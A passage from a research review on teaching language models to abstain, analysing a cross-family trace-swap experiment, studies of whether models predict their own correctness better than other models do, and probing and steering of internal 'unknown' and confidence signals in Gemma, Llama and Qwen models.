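| Within-family | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 28.7% | 15.4% | 57.8% | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Within-family | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 0.7% | 24.9% | 4.3% | 58.9% | 73.9% | 66.6% |

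All four cross-family students abstained about as rarely as they had before training, and Qwen2.5-7B abstained even less. Their recall was between 98.8% and 100%, as expected from models that answer nearly everything. Precision rose by less than 4 points in each case, compared with 10 to 18 points when the same models trained on their own traces.

Within a family, the smaller model's traces worked well for the larger one. Qwen2.5-7B abstained almost as often after training on Qwen2.5-3B's traces as after training on its own. Gemma-2-9B abstained slightly more often with Gemma-2-2B's traces than with its own, but a smaller share of its abstentions were proper (about 61%, compared with 71%).

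Traces from the larger model in each family were much less effective. Qwen2.5-3B abstained about half as often with Qwen2.5-7B's traces as with its own. Gemma-2-2B abstained on only 4.3% of questions after training on Gemma-2-9B's traces, about the same as the 4.1% it reached with traces from Qwen.

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the cross-family failures to "family-specific uncertainty representations". They hypothesize that each family represents uncertainty internally in its own way, which traces from another family don't match. They conclude that traces should come from the same family or from a higher-capacity model.

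Their results don't support the advice about capacity. Both students with a larger teacher from their own family learned much less from it than from their own traces, while both students with a smaller one learned nearly as much. Each figure comes from a single training run. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 28.3% and 0.3%, but it may explain the difference between 0.9% and 1.5%.

### Where knowledge mismatch fits and where it doesn't

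Knowledge mismatch explains the within-family results quite well. Suppose that the larger model can answer every question the smaller one can, and that the training questions are about as hard as the test questions. Gemma-2-9B answers 77.0% of questions correctly and Gemma-2-2B answers 58.5%. The larger model would then correctly answer 18.5 of the 41.5 percentage points that the smaller one misses, so about 45% of the training questions that the student can't answer would come with an answer. For the Qwen pair, the same calculation gives 26%.

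The student with the larger mismatch learned less. When trained on the other model's traces, Gemma-2-2B retained about a sixth of the abstention that its own traces had produced, and Qwen2.5-3B retained just over half. The successful transfers were those from a smaller teacher to a larger student, where this kind of mismatch disappears because the student has all of the teacher's knowledge.

The cross-family results are harder to explain this way. Qwen2.5-7B gets 32.2% of questions wrong and Gemma-2-9B gets 22.0% wrong, so Qwen's data should contain more abstentions than Gemma's. But the Gemma student trained on Qwen's data abstained on only 1.5% of questions.

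The two models might be able to answer very different questions, in which case many of Qwen's answers would be to questions Gemma can't answer. Answers would outnumber abstentions on those questions only if the questions both models can answer made up less than about 56% of the total. If the two models' abilities to answer a question were unrelated, this overlap would be about 52%. The actual overlap is probably well above that, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The two small models are in a similar position, with thresholds of 35% and 36% and a chance overlap of 32%. Only the transfer from Gemma-2-9B to Qwen2.5-7B is easy to attribute to mismatch, because that teacher can answer considerably more questions than its student.

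The filter makes this calculation less certain. It removes mistakes that the teacher repeats, so a teacher that often repeats its mistakes could leave few abstention traces. The paper doesn't report the share of abstentions in any of the datasets.

Still, the datasets must have contained enough abstentions to teach the behaviour to some models. After training on Qwen2.5-7B's traces, Qwen2.5-7B itself abstained on 28.3% of questions, Qwen2.5-3B on 15.4%, and Gemma-2-9B on just 1.5%. For all four teachers, abstention was highest in the teacher itself, lower in the other model of its family, and lowest in the other family. This is good evidence that family matters in some way, and it means that the teacher's rate of abstention can't be the whole explanation.

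### What "family" could mean here

Models from one family share an architecture and a tokenizer, but they also tend to know the same facts, make the same mistakes and write in the same style. The swap changes all of these together, so it can't show that internal representations are responsible.

The proposed mechanism also needs an extra step, because the training data is text and contains none of the teacher's internal activity. Perhaps training links the student's own internal sign of doubt to abstaining. That would work only if the abstention traces came from questions that made the student doubtful. Borrowed abstention traces come from questions that made the *teacher* doubtful, so the link would be weaker.

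But this largely repeats the knowledge explanation. If two models doubt different questions because they know different facts, we don't need to assume that they also represent doubt differently. The hypothesis is a separate explanation only if it predicts that transfer fails even on questions where both models are equally unsure.

The way Altinisik and colleagues made the original traces also counts against a simple version of their hypothesis. Gemma-3-27B wrote the verification questions and consistency judgments for every model, including the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B therefore learned to abstain by training on traces in which a Gemma model wrote the passages expressing doubt. Text from another family didn't prevent learning as long as the answers were Qwen's own. If something in the borrowed text caused the failure, it was probably in the answers.

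Abstention also sometimes transfers between families. The Llama student that Cheng and colleagues trained on labels from Mistral and Baichuan models abstained more than it did when trained on its own labels. This couldn't have happened if differences in representation blocked transfer altogether.

Altinisik and colleagues didn't measure any internal representations when they swapped the traces. Comparing representations would require care, because two models may differ internally only because their developers trained them differently. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gave models from three families the same abstention and safety training to reduce this problem.

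### What the students may have been doing

Neither explanation accounts for the fact that the student can make the final decision by comparing two answers it has already written, without an internal sense of doubt. In every teacher's traces, the rule is to abstain when the two answers disagree, and the filter removed all exceptions. A student that had learned this rule would apply it to its own answers, regardless of the teacher's knowledge.

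So a student that hardly ever abstains may have stopped contradicting itself, may contradict itself and answer anyway, or may skip the check entirely. The paper doesn't report how often any of these happened, but its figures give some indication.

#### Skipping the check

Qwen2.5-3B is the student most likely to have learned almost nothing. After training on Gemma-2-2B's traces, it answered 55.5% of questions correctly and 40.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 4.0%. All three figures match the untrained model's to the first decimal place, though even unhelpful fine-tuning would normally change them a little.

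The training was gentle. The learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, started at 5 × 10⁻⁷. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on an Arabic and English model built on Gemma-3-27B, reports a peak rate twice as high for continued pre-training and describes it as deliberately conservative. Altinisik and colleagues trained for two epochs in batches of 640 traces, or at most 274 updates, and fewer after filtering.

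But the same settings raised Qwen2.5-3B's abstention from 4.0% to 28.7% when it trained on its own traces, so the learning rate wasn't too low to teach abstention in general. It may have been too low for unfamiliar text, if most of the student's updates went to adjusting to Gemma's style. Training for longer, or at several learning rates, would show whether the student learns abstention from Gemma's traces slowly or not at all.

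#### Answering despite a contradiction

The precision and abstention rates of the other three cross-family students imply that they gave 1.5 to 1.9 more correct answers per hundred questions than before training. A student could achieve this by noticing a mistake and replying with the revised answer. On the Peanuts question, it would write "Eisenhower", then "Truman", and reply "Truman". This would be useful, though it isn't what the traces were supposed to teach.

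A similar gain occurs after training on self-generated traces, although abstention hides it. To measure it, we add the needless abstentions to the correct answers and subtract the untrained model's correct answers, which gives the number of questions that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong. This net gain is between 1.3 and 2.5 per hundred questions for the four models trained on their own traces, and about 2 for these three cross-family students. Rechecking the question may therefore help whichever model wrote the traces.

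Larger teachers in the same family produced the largest accuracy gains, 6.4 percentage points for both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Of the three sets of traces, those from Gemma-2-9B improved Gemma-2-2B's accuracy the most, but training on them did very little to help it learn when to abstain. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably count that training as a success.

#### No longer contradicting itself

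The students may also have learned to repeat their first answer. Copying is easy to learn from this data because a good teacher's trace usually contains two matching answers when the teacher answers correctly, and the student's first answer is in its context when it writes the revised one.

A student trained on its own traces has some protection against this. The traces in which the answers differ come from questions that were difficult for the student itself, so it can learn to reconsider when it is uncertain. In a borrowed trace, the wrong first answer is the teacher's. If the teacher gets the president in 1950 wrong but the student can already answer Truman, the student may only learn to correct errors it can already detect, which won't help with its own errors.

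This would be a knowledge mismatch inside the trace, separate from the mismatch in the final labels. It doesn't fully explain the results, because Gemma-2-9B must have recognised many of Gemma-2-2B's mistakes and still learned to abstain on those questions. For the explanation to hold, models in one family would have to be uncertain about many of the same questions, even when one model can answer more of them correctly.

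### Experiments that could settle it

The quickest test, which requires no further training, would be to count how many of the trained students' replies include the check, how many of those checks contain two different answers, and how many of those disagreements lead to abstention. Few disagreements would mean the student had stopped contradicting itself, but if there were many and the student rarely abstained, it would have failed to learn the rule.

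An experiment could separate the effect of knowledge from that of other things families share by keeping only the questions that the teacher and student both answered correctly and consistently, or both answered wrongly and inconsistently. The teacher's decision to answer or abstain would then also be correct for the student. If a Gemma student learned to abstain after training on these Qwen traces, mismatched knowledge would be the likely cause of the original failure. If it still answered everything, the cause would have to lie in the text of the answers or in the models' internal workings. Because the selection makes the dataset smaller, a fair comparison would also need a control trained on the same number of the student's own traces.

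The original design also leaves out some informative pairs. The within-family pairs all differ substantially in size, while the cross-family pairs are close. Training Gemma-2-9B on traces from Qwen2.5-3B would show whether a smaller teacher also helps across families. Gemma-3-4B could be another useful teacher for Gemma-2-2B, because the two are from different generations but answer similar shares of TriviaQA questions correctly (57.1% and 58.5%). Altinisik and colleagues had already made traces for all of these models.

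As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the swap. *Fanar 2.0* included structured self-verification in training, using answers from an intermediate checkpoint (a saved version of a model partway through training). It took its Arabic reasoning traces from another family, Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

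## Predicting whether another model's answer is right

If each model family had its own way of representing uncertainty, a model should predict its own mistakes better than a model from another family could. Several groups have tested this, mostly for reasons unrelated to abstention data, and they usually found little or no advantage. This is the strongest evidence against Altinisik and colleagues' explanation for their failed trace swap. But predicting mistakes differs somewhat from learning to abstain, so both results could be right.

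### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, defined two probabilities that later studies use. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. P(IK) is closer than P(True) to the "I don't know" labels of knowledge probing, which also depend only on the question.

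To train a model to estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question, graded them, and used the grades as targets. The estimates respond sensibly to new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, a 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%.

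A model could also do well at this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test whether P(IK) reflected anything specific to the model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pre-training data. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to estimate its own P(IK) on TriviaQA and looked at the test questions that only one of the two got right. A's estimates averaged 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. B's averaged 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. So each model could tell the two groups apart, but only slightly.

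They also trained each model on the other's graded answers. The table shows the AUROC of the resulting predictors.

| Predictor built from | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted itself better than A did, but A had no such advantage. Comparisons like these mix up two things, because B might just be the better predictor in general. To remove that effect, we can take the average of the two self-predictions and subtract the average of the two cross-predictions:

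self-advantage = (A on A + B on B) ÷ 2 − (A on B + B on A) ÷ 2

Each predictor and each target appears once on each side, so the predictors' general skill and the targets' difficulty cancel out. The result is 0.013, far smaller than the 0.36 by which these predictors beat chance.

### Judging another family's answers

Models A and B came from one developer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) worked across model families, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model to judge whether a given answer was correct, which makes their measure a trained version of P(True). Training on about 1,000 graded answers was almost as useful as training on 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

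Mistral 7B distinguished LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these uncertainty estimates probably aren't specific to a model, and that one strong model could estimate the uncertainty of many others, including models available only through an API.

Kapoor and colleagues then tested what the predictors had learned. A predictor might check the answer against its stored knowledge, or it might just learn which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers. To separate the two, they replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help to predict the label. The resulting predictor was surprisingly good but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers, so both kinds of learning contribute.

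This complicates the comparison between Mistral and LLaMA. A predictor that can see the answer can use its own knowledge to catch mistakes, and Mistral seems to be the more capable model. On a set of easy programming problems in the same study, it solved 27.4% and LLaMA-2 7B solved 3.2%. Even if LLaMA has some private information about when it is wrong, Mistral might still predict LLaMA's errors better because it has more knowledge.

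### With and without the answer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues dealt with this in *Generalized Correctness Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) by running the comparison both with and without the answer visible. They used Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have the same number of layers and the same internal width, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly.

Each model wrote free-form responses to MMLU questions, and a judge model with access to the reference answers graded them. Xiao and colleagues call these graded responses the model's history. They then trained each model on each history, using about 10,000 examples per run, and tested it on about 3,500 others. Every example ended in "yes" or "no", and they computed the training loss only on that word. A trained model's confidence is the probability it gives to "yes".

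When the answer is visible, the predictor gets the question and the target's full response and judges whether the response is correct. Qwen has an advantage here because it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%, so Qwen can often answer correctly when Llama can't. When the answer is hidden, the predictor gets only the question and the name of the target model. Being able to answer the question no longer helps much, because there is no response to check. The predictor has to estimate what the *target* tends to get wrong, and if a model had private information about itself, that information should improve its predictions of its own correctness here.

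| Predictor | Target | AUROC, answer visible | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.875 | 0.753 | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.763 | 83.1% |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.784 | 0.732 | 82.8% |

Llama and Qwen learned to predict Llama's success about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753. Qwen's large lead with the answer visible had almost disappeared. Xiao and colleagues highlight the accuracies, 77.6% and 78.2%, but these aren't very informative because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "yes" would do just as well.

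The two models' scores are further apart on Qwen's answers. With the answer hidden, Qwen predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.763, and Llama predicted Qwen's success with an AUROC of 0.732. Xiao and colleagues describe the two as roughly equal, but the same averaging as before gives a self-advantage of about 0.013, the same as in the Anthropic experiment. Their appendix reports two more pairs with the answer hidden, with self-advantages of 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each result is weak evidence alone, but all four are positive, so the models seem to have very little self-knowledge rather than none.

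When models can see the answer they are judging, the self-advantage becomes negative, at −0.017 for the two large models and −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. This means the models are slightly worse at judging their own answers than each other's. A likely reason is that models tend to find their own answers more plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues had noticed.

Fine-tuning might have destroyed any self-knowledge the models had, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It separated Mistral-7B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself.

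### One predictor for eight models

If a model has no special insight into itself, training it on other models' histories does no harm and might help. Xiao and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B predictor on the combined histories of eight models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-8B itself, Llama3.1-8B, Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B. They compared it with eight other Qwen3-8B predictors, each trained on the history of one of these models.

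The general predictor had a higher AUROC for all eight targets, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. For Llama3.1-8B it scored 0.890 against 0.857, and for Gemma3-27B 0.865 against 0.811. Even for Qwen3-8B, training on all eight histories (0.867) was better than training on only its own (0.835).

Some of this gain comes from longer training, since the general predictor was trained on eight times as many examples as any single-target one. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B was 0.912 with the general predictor and 0.894 with the single-target one, which reduced the gap from 0.033 to 0.018.

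They also measured what the predictors relied on by hiding parts of the input. These are the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on the target alone | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone helps a great deal in predicting whether a model's answer is right. Other models' histories make it more useful, presumably because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Seeing the chosen option lets the predictor apply its own knowledge. Seeing the full response improves the prediction further, perhaps because a model words its answer differently when it is guessing.

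The target model's identity matters little. When Xiao and colleagues removed the model's name from the middle condition, the general predictor's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor therefore relies mostly on checking the answer and estimating how hard the question is, and only slightly on knowledge of the particular model.

A developer can also use such a predictor to make a model abstain without abstention training, by withholding answers that fall below a confidence threshold. With the threshold set so that 5% of the remaining answers were wrong, the general predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, and 10.8% more than a single-target predictor. This method requires running a second model on every answer, which took about an eighth of a second per answer in these tests.

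### Unseen models and unseen datasets

The general predictor also worked on models that weren't among the eight. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, it had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own history did slightly worse, at 0.853 and 0.026. Phi-3-mini's untrained judgment of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.643.

For Qwen3-32B, the general predictor's ECE was 0.029, better than the model's own 0.074 but slightly worse than the 0.022 of a predictor trained on the model's history. The AUROCs for this model were all between 0.861 and 0.877. Phi-3-mini is the harder test because the training data included five Qwen models and no Phi models.

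Moving to a new dataset was harder than moving to a new model. Xiao and colleagues tested the general predictor, trained on MMLU, on TriviaQA. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. This is a problem for abstention because a threshold that gives a 5% error rate on one dataset may give a very different rate on another.

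Xiao and colleagues repaired the calibration with only 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers. They used these to fit a curve that converts the predictor's stated confidence into the observed rate of being right. The ECE fell to 0.031. The AUROC stayed at 0.896, as expected, since adjusting the scale of the scores leaves their order almost unchanged. The predictor's ability to tell better answers from worse ones transferred to the new dataset, but its confidence had to be adjusted to match how often answers there are right.

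### The case for privileged access

Other researchers have found that models know things about themselves that outsiders can't learn, which they call privileged access. The standard test for it comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and compared how well each predicted the first model's behaviour in new situations. If the first model does better, it must be using something that isn't in the examples.

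Each prediction was about how a model would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an even or odd number, what the second character of its reply would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too, without any new training in self-prediction.

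The models did badly at predictions about long outputs such as stories, and the skill didn't carry over to related tasks.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its own response by simulating itself, that is, by working out the response internally and then reading off the property. This would explain why their result differs so much from that of Xiao and colleagues. A model that simulates its response to a trivia question learns what it would say, so it can report the second character, but it doesn't learn whether the response is true. A model that believes Toronto is the capital of Canada can predict that it will answer "Toronto", but that won't help it notice the mistake. Simulation could help only indirectly, if the model also detected how weakly it held the belief.

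The 17-point gap may reflect similarity between models rather than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training data may make a model easier for itself to predict than for another model. Using a stronger model, GPT-4o, as the outside predictor accounts for differences in ability, but not for GPT-4o being less similar to Llama than Llama is to itself. A close relative of Llama might have predicted it almost as well as Llama did. This would still matter for transfer between families, because models in the same family share that kind of similarity.

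Work from 2026 is divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared explanations of a model's answer from the model itself with explanations from a model of another family that had given the same answer. It measured how much each helped a third model predict the first model's behaviour. Self-explanations helped more in every family tested, even when the outside explainer was stronger. Some of the models could draw on their own written reasoning, which the outside explainer couldn't see, but the advantage also held for Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning.

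*Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, applied the test from *Looking Inward* to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to predict how changes to a prompt would alter the target model's answer. For both targets, the other model, trained on the same data about the target, predicted these changes as well as the target did.

These four studies are about behaviour, explanations or language. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness and is the most direct challenge to Xiao and colleagues. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either the target or another model as it read the question. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On complete test sets, the results resembled those of Xiao and colleagues. Another model's activity was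 as useful as the target's own in mathematics, and for two of the three targets on factual questions.

But Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison hides self-knowledge. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier reading Gemma's activity could predict Qwen's success well just by detecting whether Gemma knew the answer. To prevent this, they scored the same classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target model's own activity then gave predictions about 5% better on factual questions, for every model and dataset, but there was still no difference in mathematics. This fits the idea that factual recall depends on what a particular model has memorised, while a hard maths problem tends to be hard for every model.

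The 5% gap probably overstates how much privileged information a model has about its own correctness. On the questions where the models differ, Gemma is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so a classifier that predicts Qwen's correctness from Gemma's activity is misled by signs of Gemma's own success. Part of the gap therefore comes from this classifier doing worse, rather than from the one that reads Qwen's own activity doing better. But Gemma's activity can mislead a classifier in this way only if it contains information about Gemma's own success, so at least some models must have privileged information.

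### Why the trace swap could still fail

Abstention labels borrowed from another model are wrong on the questions where the two models differ. A small amount of private knowledge on those questions, which are 20% of the total, might therefore matter more for training than its effect on overall AUROC suggests.

The 80% figure also allows a better estimate of how far mismatched labels can explain the swap. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B both took part in it, and without abstention training they answer about 77% and 67% of TriviaQA questions correctly. If they agree on 80% of the questions, they differ on 20%, and both are right on (77 + 67 − 20) ÷ 2 = 62%. Qwen then answers only 5 of the 23 percentage points that Gemma misses, so 78% of the questions Gemma can't answer would be ones that Qwen also gets wrong. Mismatched labels are therefore an unlikely reason for the Gemma student's 1.5% abstention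 rate. In the other direction, Gemma answers 15 of the 33 points that Qwen misses, or about 45%, which makes mismatch a much more plausible cause. (The 80% is an average over three pairs of models and three datasets, and the filter on the traces may have changed these proportions.)

Models can be so good at predicting each other's mistakes and so bad at learning from each other's traces when to abstain partly because the two kinds of training contain different information. Most of the predictors above learned from the target's own graded answers. When Qwen learned to predict Llama, its training data recorded where Llama had been right and wrong. The traces in the swap record the teacher's mistakes and contain none of the student's answers. A Gemma student trained on Qwen's traces could therefore become good at predicting Qwen without learning anything about Gemma.

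Models seem able to learn where another model's knowledge ends. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) shows that, within the LLaMA family, a small model's activations can be used to predict when a much larger model will be confident about the next word, with an AUROC above 0.9. A student model with this ability might closely follow a larger teacher's labels and so try to answer questions that only the teacher can answer.

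This can't be the full explanation, though. A Gemma student that had learned where Qwen2.5-7B goes wrong would have abstained on about a third of the questions, including some it should have answered. The actual student almost never abstained.

The other difference is between having information about mistakes and acting on it. A correctness predictor can have a good AUROC even if all its probabilities are high, but an abstaining model has to make "I don't know" its most likely reply. When Llama3-70B predicted its own success with the answer hidden, its AUROC was 0.747, so its confidence was useful for identifying the questions it would get wrong. But if it had abstained whenever its confidence fell below 50%, it would have made the right decision no more often than a model that answers everything. The students in the trace swap may likewise have had a higher probability of abstaining on the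 questions they got wrong, but hardly ever one high enough to change the reply.

One could check this by comparing the probability that the existing students assign to abstaining on questions they answer correctly and incorrectly. An AUROC well above that of the untrained model would mean that knowledge of uncertainty had transferred and only the threshold was wrong, so the repair might be as easy as it was for TriviaQA. If the AUROC were near 0.5, nothing useful would have transferred.

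The predictors also had a much easier task to learn. All of their training loss fell on a single word stating whether an answer was right. A verification trace spreads the loss over several answers, a verification question and a judgment, and the decision to abstain is a small part of the text. A predictor trained on one target's history also received about 625 updates, compared with at most 274 for the students in the swap.

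The results for unseen models limit how much the missing data can explain. The general predictor wasn't trained on Phi-3-mini's graded answers, yet it beat a predictor that was. A predictor can therefore work without training on the target model's own answers, even when the target comes from a different family.

But the general predictor could read Phi-3-mini's responses and compare them with what Qwen3-8B knows. A student deciding whether to trust its own answer has only its own knowledge to check it against. The general predictor had also learned from eight models, so their shared patterns would have outweighed the quirks of any one model, whereas each student in the swap had a single teacher. Xiao and colleagues tested the unseen models only with the response visible. Testing the predictor on an unseen model with the answer hidden would be much closer to the student's situation. If it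 still did well, the missing data would explain very little of the swap's failure, and the more likely cause would be the form of the traces or the step from knowing to abstaining.

The success with eight histories also suggests changing the swap so that a student trains on traces from several families at once, with an abstention wherever most of the teachers failed. The student is likely to fail questions that most models fail, so these labels should fit it better than those of any single teacher with similar knowledge. They would still be wrong for facts that only the student knows or only the student lacks.

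## Whether models represent not knowing in the same way

Researchers have found broadly similar internal signals of not knowing an answer in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The models seem to differ more in how strongly these signals affect their replies. Even if every family had the same signals, a model trained on another's text might not learn to act on them.

### Reading and changing hidden states

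A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and each of its hidden states has 3,584 numbers, so we can think of a hidden state as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Many properties of a text, such as whether its tone is positive, seem to correspond to directions in that space.

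A linear probe tests whether a model's hidden states contain particular information. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the hidden-state values that separates the two groups. If the same sum also separates new examples, the hidden states contain the information, though the model might not use it.

Steering tests for use. While the model is running, researchers add a direction *d* to the hidden state *h*:

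h ← h + α d

The number α sets how strongly a direction *d* is added to the model's hidden states. A common choice for *d* is the average hidden state on one group of examples minus the average on another. If adding a direction for ignorance makes the model abstain on questions it would otherwise answer, the direction affects behaviour. Researchers usually compare the result with the effect of adding random directions, because any large disturbance can change a model's output.

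Two models' hidden states don't correspond number by number. Training starts from random values, so the 500th number in a Gemma hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th in a Qwen one. Two models could therefore represent ignorance "in the same way" only in the looser sense that similar signals have similar effects or that a translation turns one model's signal into the other's.

### Unfamiliar names

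In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that a model recognises the person or thing a question is about. They asked Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

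They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. For each feature, they calculated

separation score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

and picked the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest. In Gemma-2-2B, this "unknown" feature is active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on the film title "20 Angry Men", but not on LeBron James or "12 Angry Men". Another feature does the reverse.

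Llama 3.1 8B has a similar pair. For all three models, the researchers checked the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma-2-2B abstain on almost 100% of questions about unknown entities. Removing the model's ability to write in that direction greatly reduced abstention. Adding the "known" direction reduced abstention slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, and in Llama the "known" direction didn't reduce abstention.

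The added steering vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and stronger steering didn't always increase abstention. At one steering strength, Gemma-2-2B responded that it couldn't find any information about Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it didn't know. At a somewhat higher strength, it called him a professional soccer player.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. When a model recalls a fact about a known entity, certain components in later layers attend to the entity's name and copy the fact to the position where the answer will appear. The "unknown" direction reduces that attention. It did so more than random features in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma-2-2B and 10 of 10 in Llama, but in only 1 of 10 in Gemma-2-9B, where the second-best "unknown" feature did so in 9 of 10. On this measure, the smaller Gemma model is more like Llama than like the larger Gemma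 model, which fits poorly with the idea that families are the natural unit of comparison.

The features came from the base models, before any chat training, and still affected abstention in the chat models. This is the most useful finding for abstention training because it suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model to abstain in response to a signal it already has. A student model probably already represents not knowing and doesn't need to learn this from its teacher.

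They found another signal in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, where one feature predicted with an AUROC of 0.73 whether the model's answer would be wrong on questions it had chosen to answer. The same feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

### From confidence to abstention

A model can be more or less confident about a fact, and entity recognition captures little of that variation. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen answer in the round without the abstention option.

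In OpenAI's GPT-4o, this score predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

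They steered only Gemma 3 27B. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average hidden states on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. The strongest push was about 6% of the hidden state's length. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when pushed toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed toward high confidence.

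The effect is big, but the direction may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the fifth option, which was to abstain. In the low-confidence group, these averaged 29% and 27%, so Gemma had been close to abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent an inclination to pick the fifth option. The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the fifth option, which is almost the same as the abstention it is meant to explain. The result is strong evidence that one direction can control abstention, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer.

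Steering also changed the number of answers much more than their accuracy. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, precision fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. A probe on Gemma's hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, so on these questions Gemma relied on a confidence signal that contained little information about whether its answers were correct.

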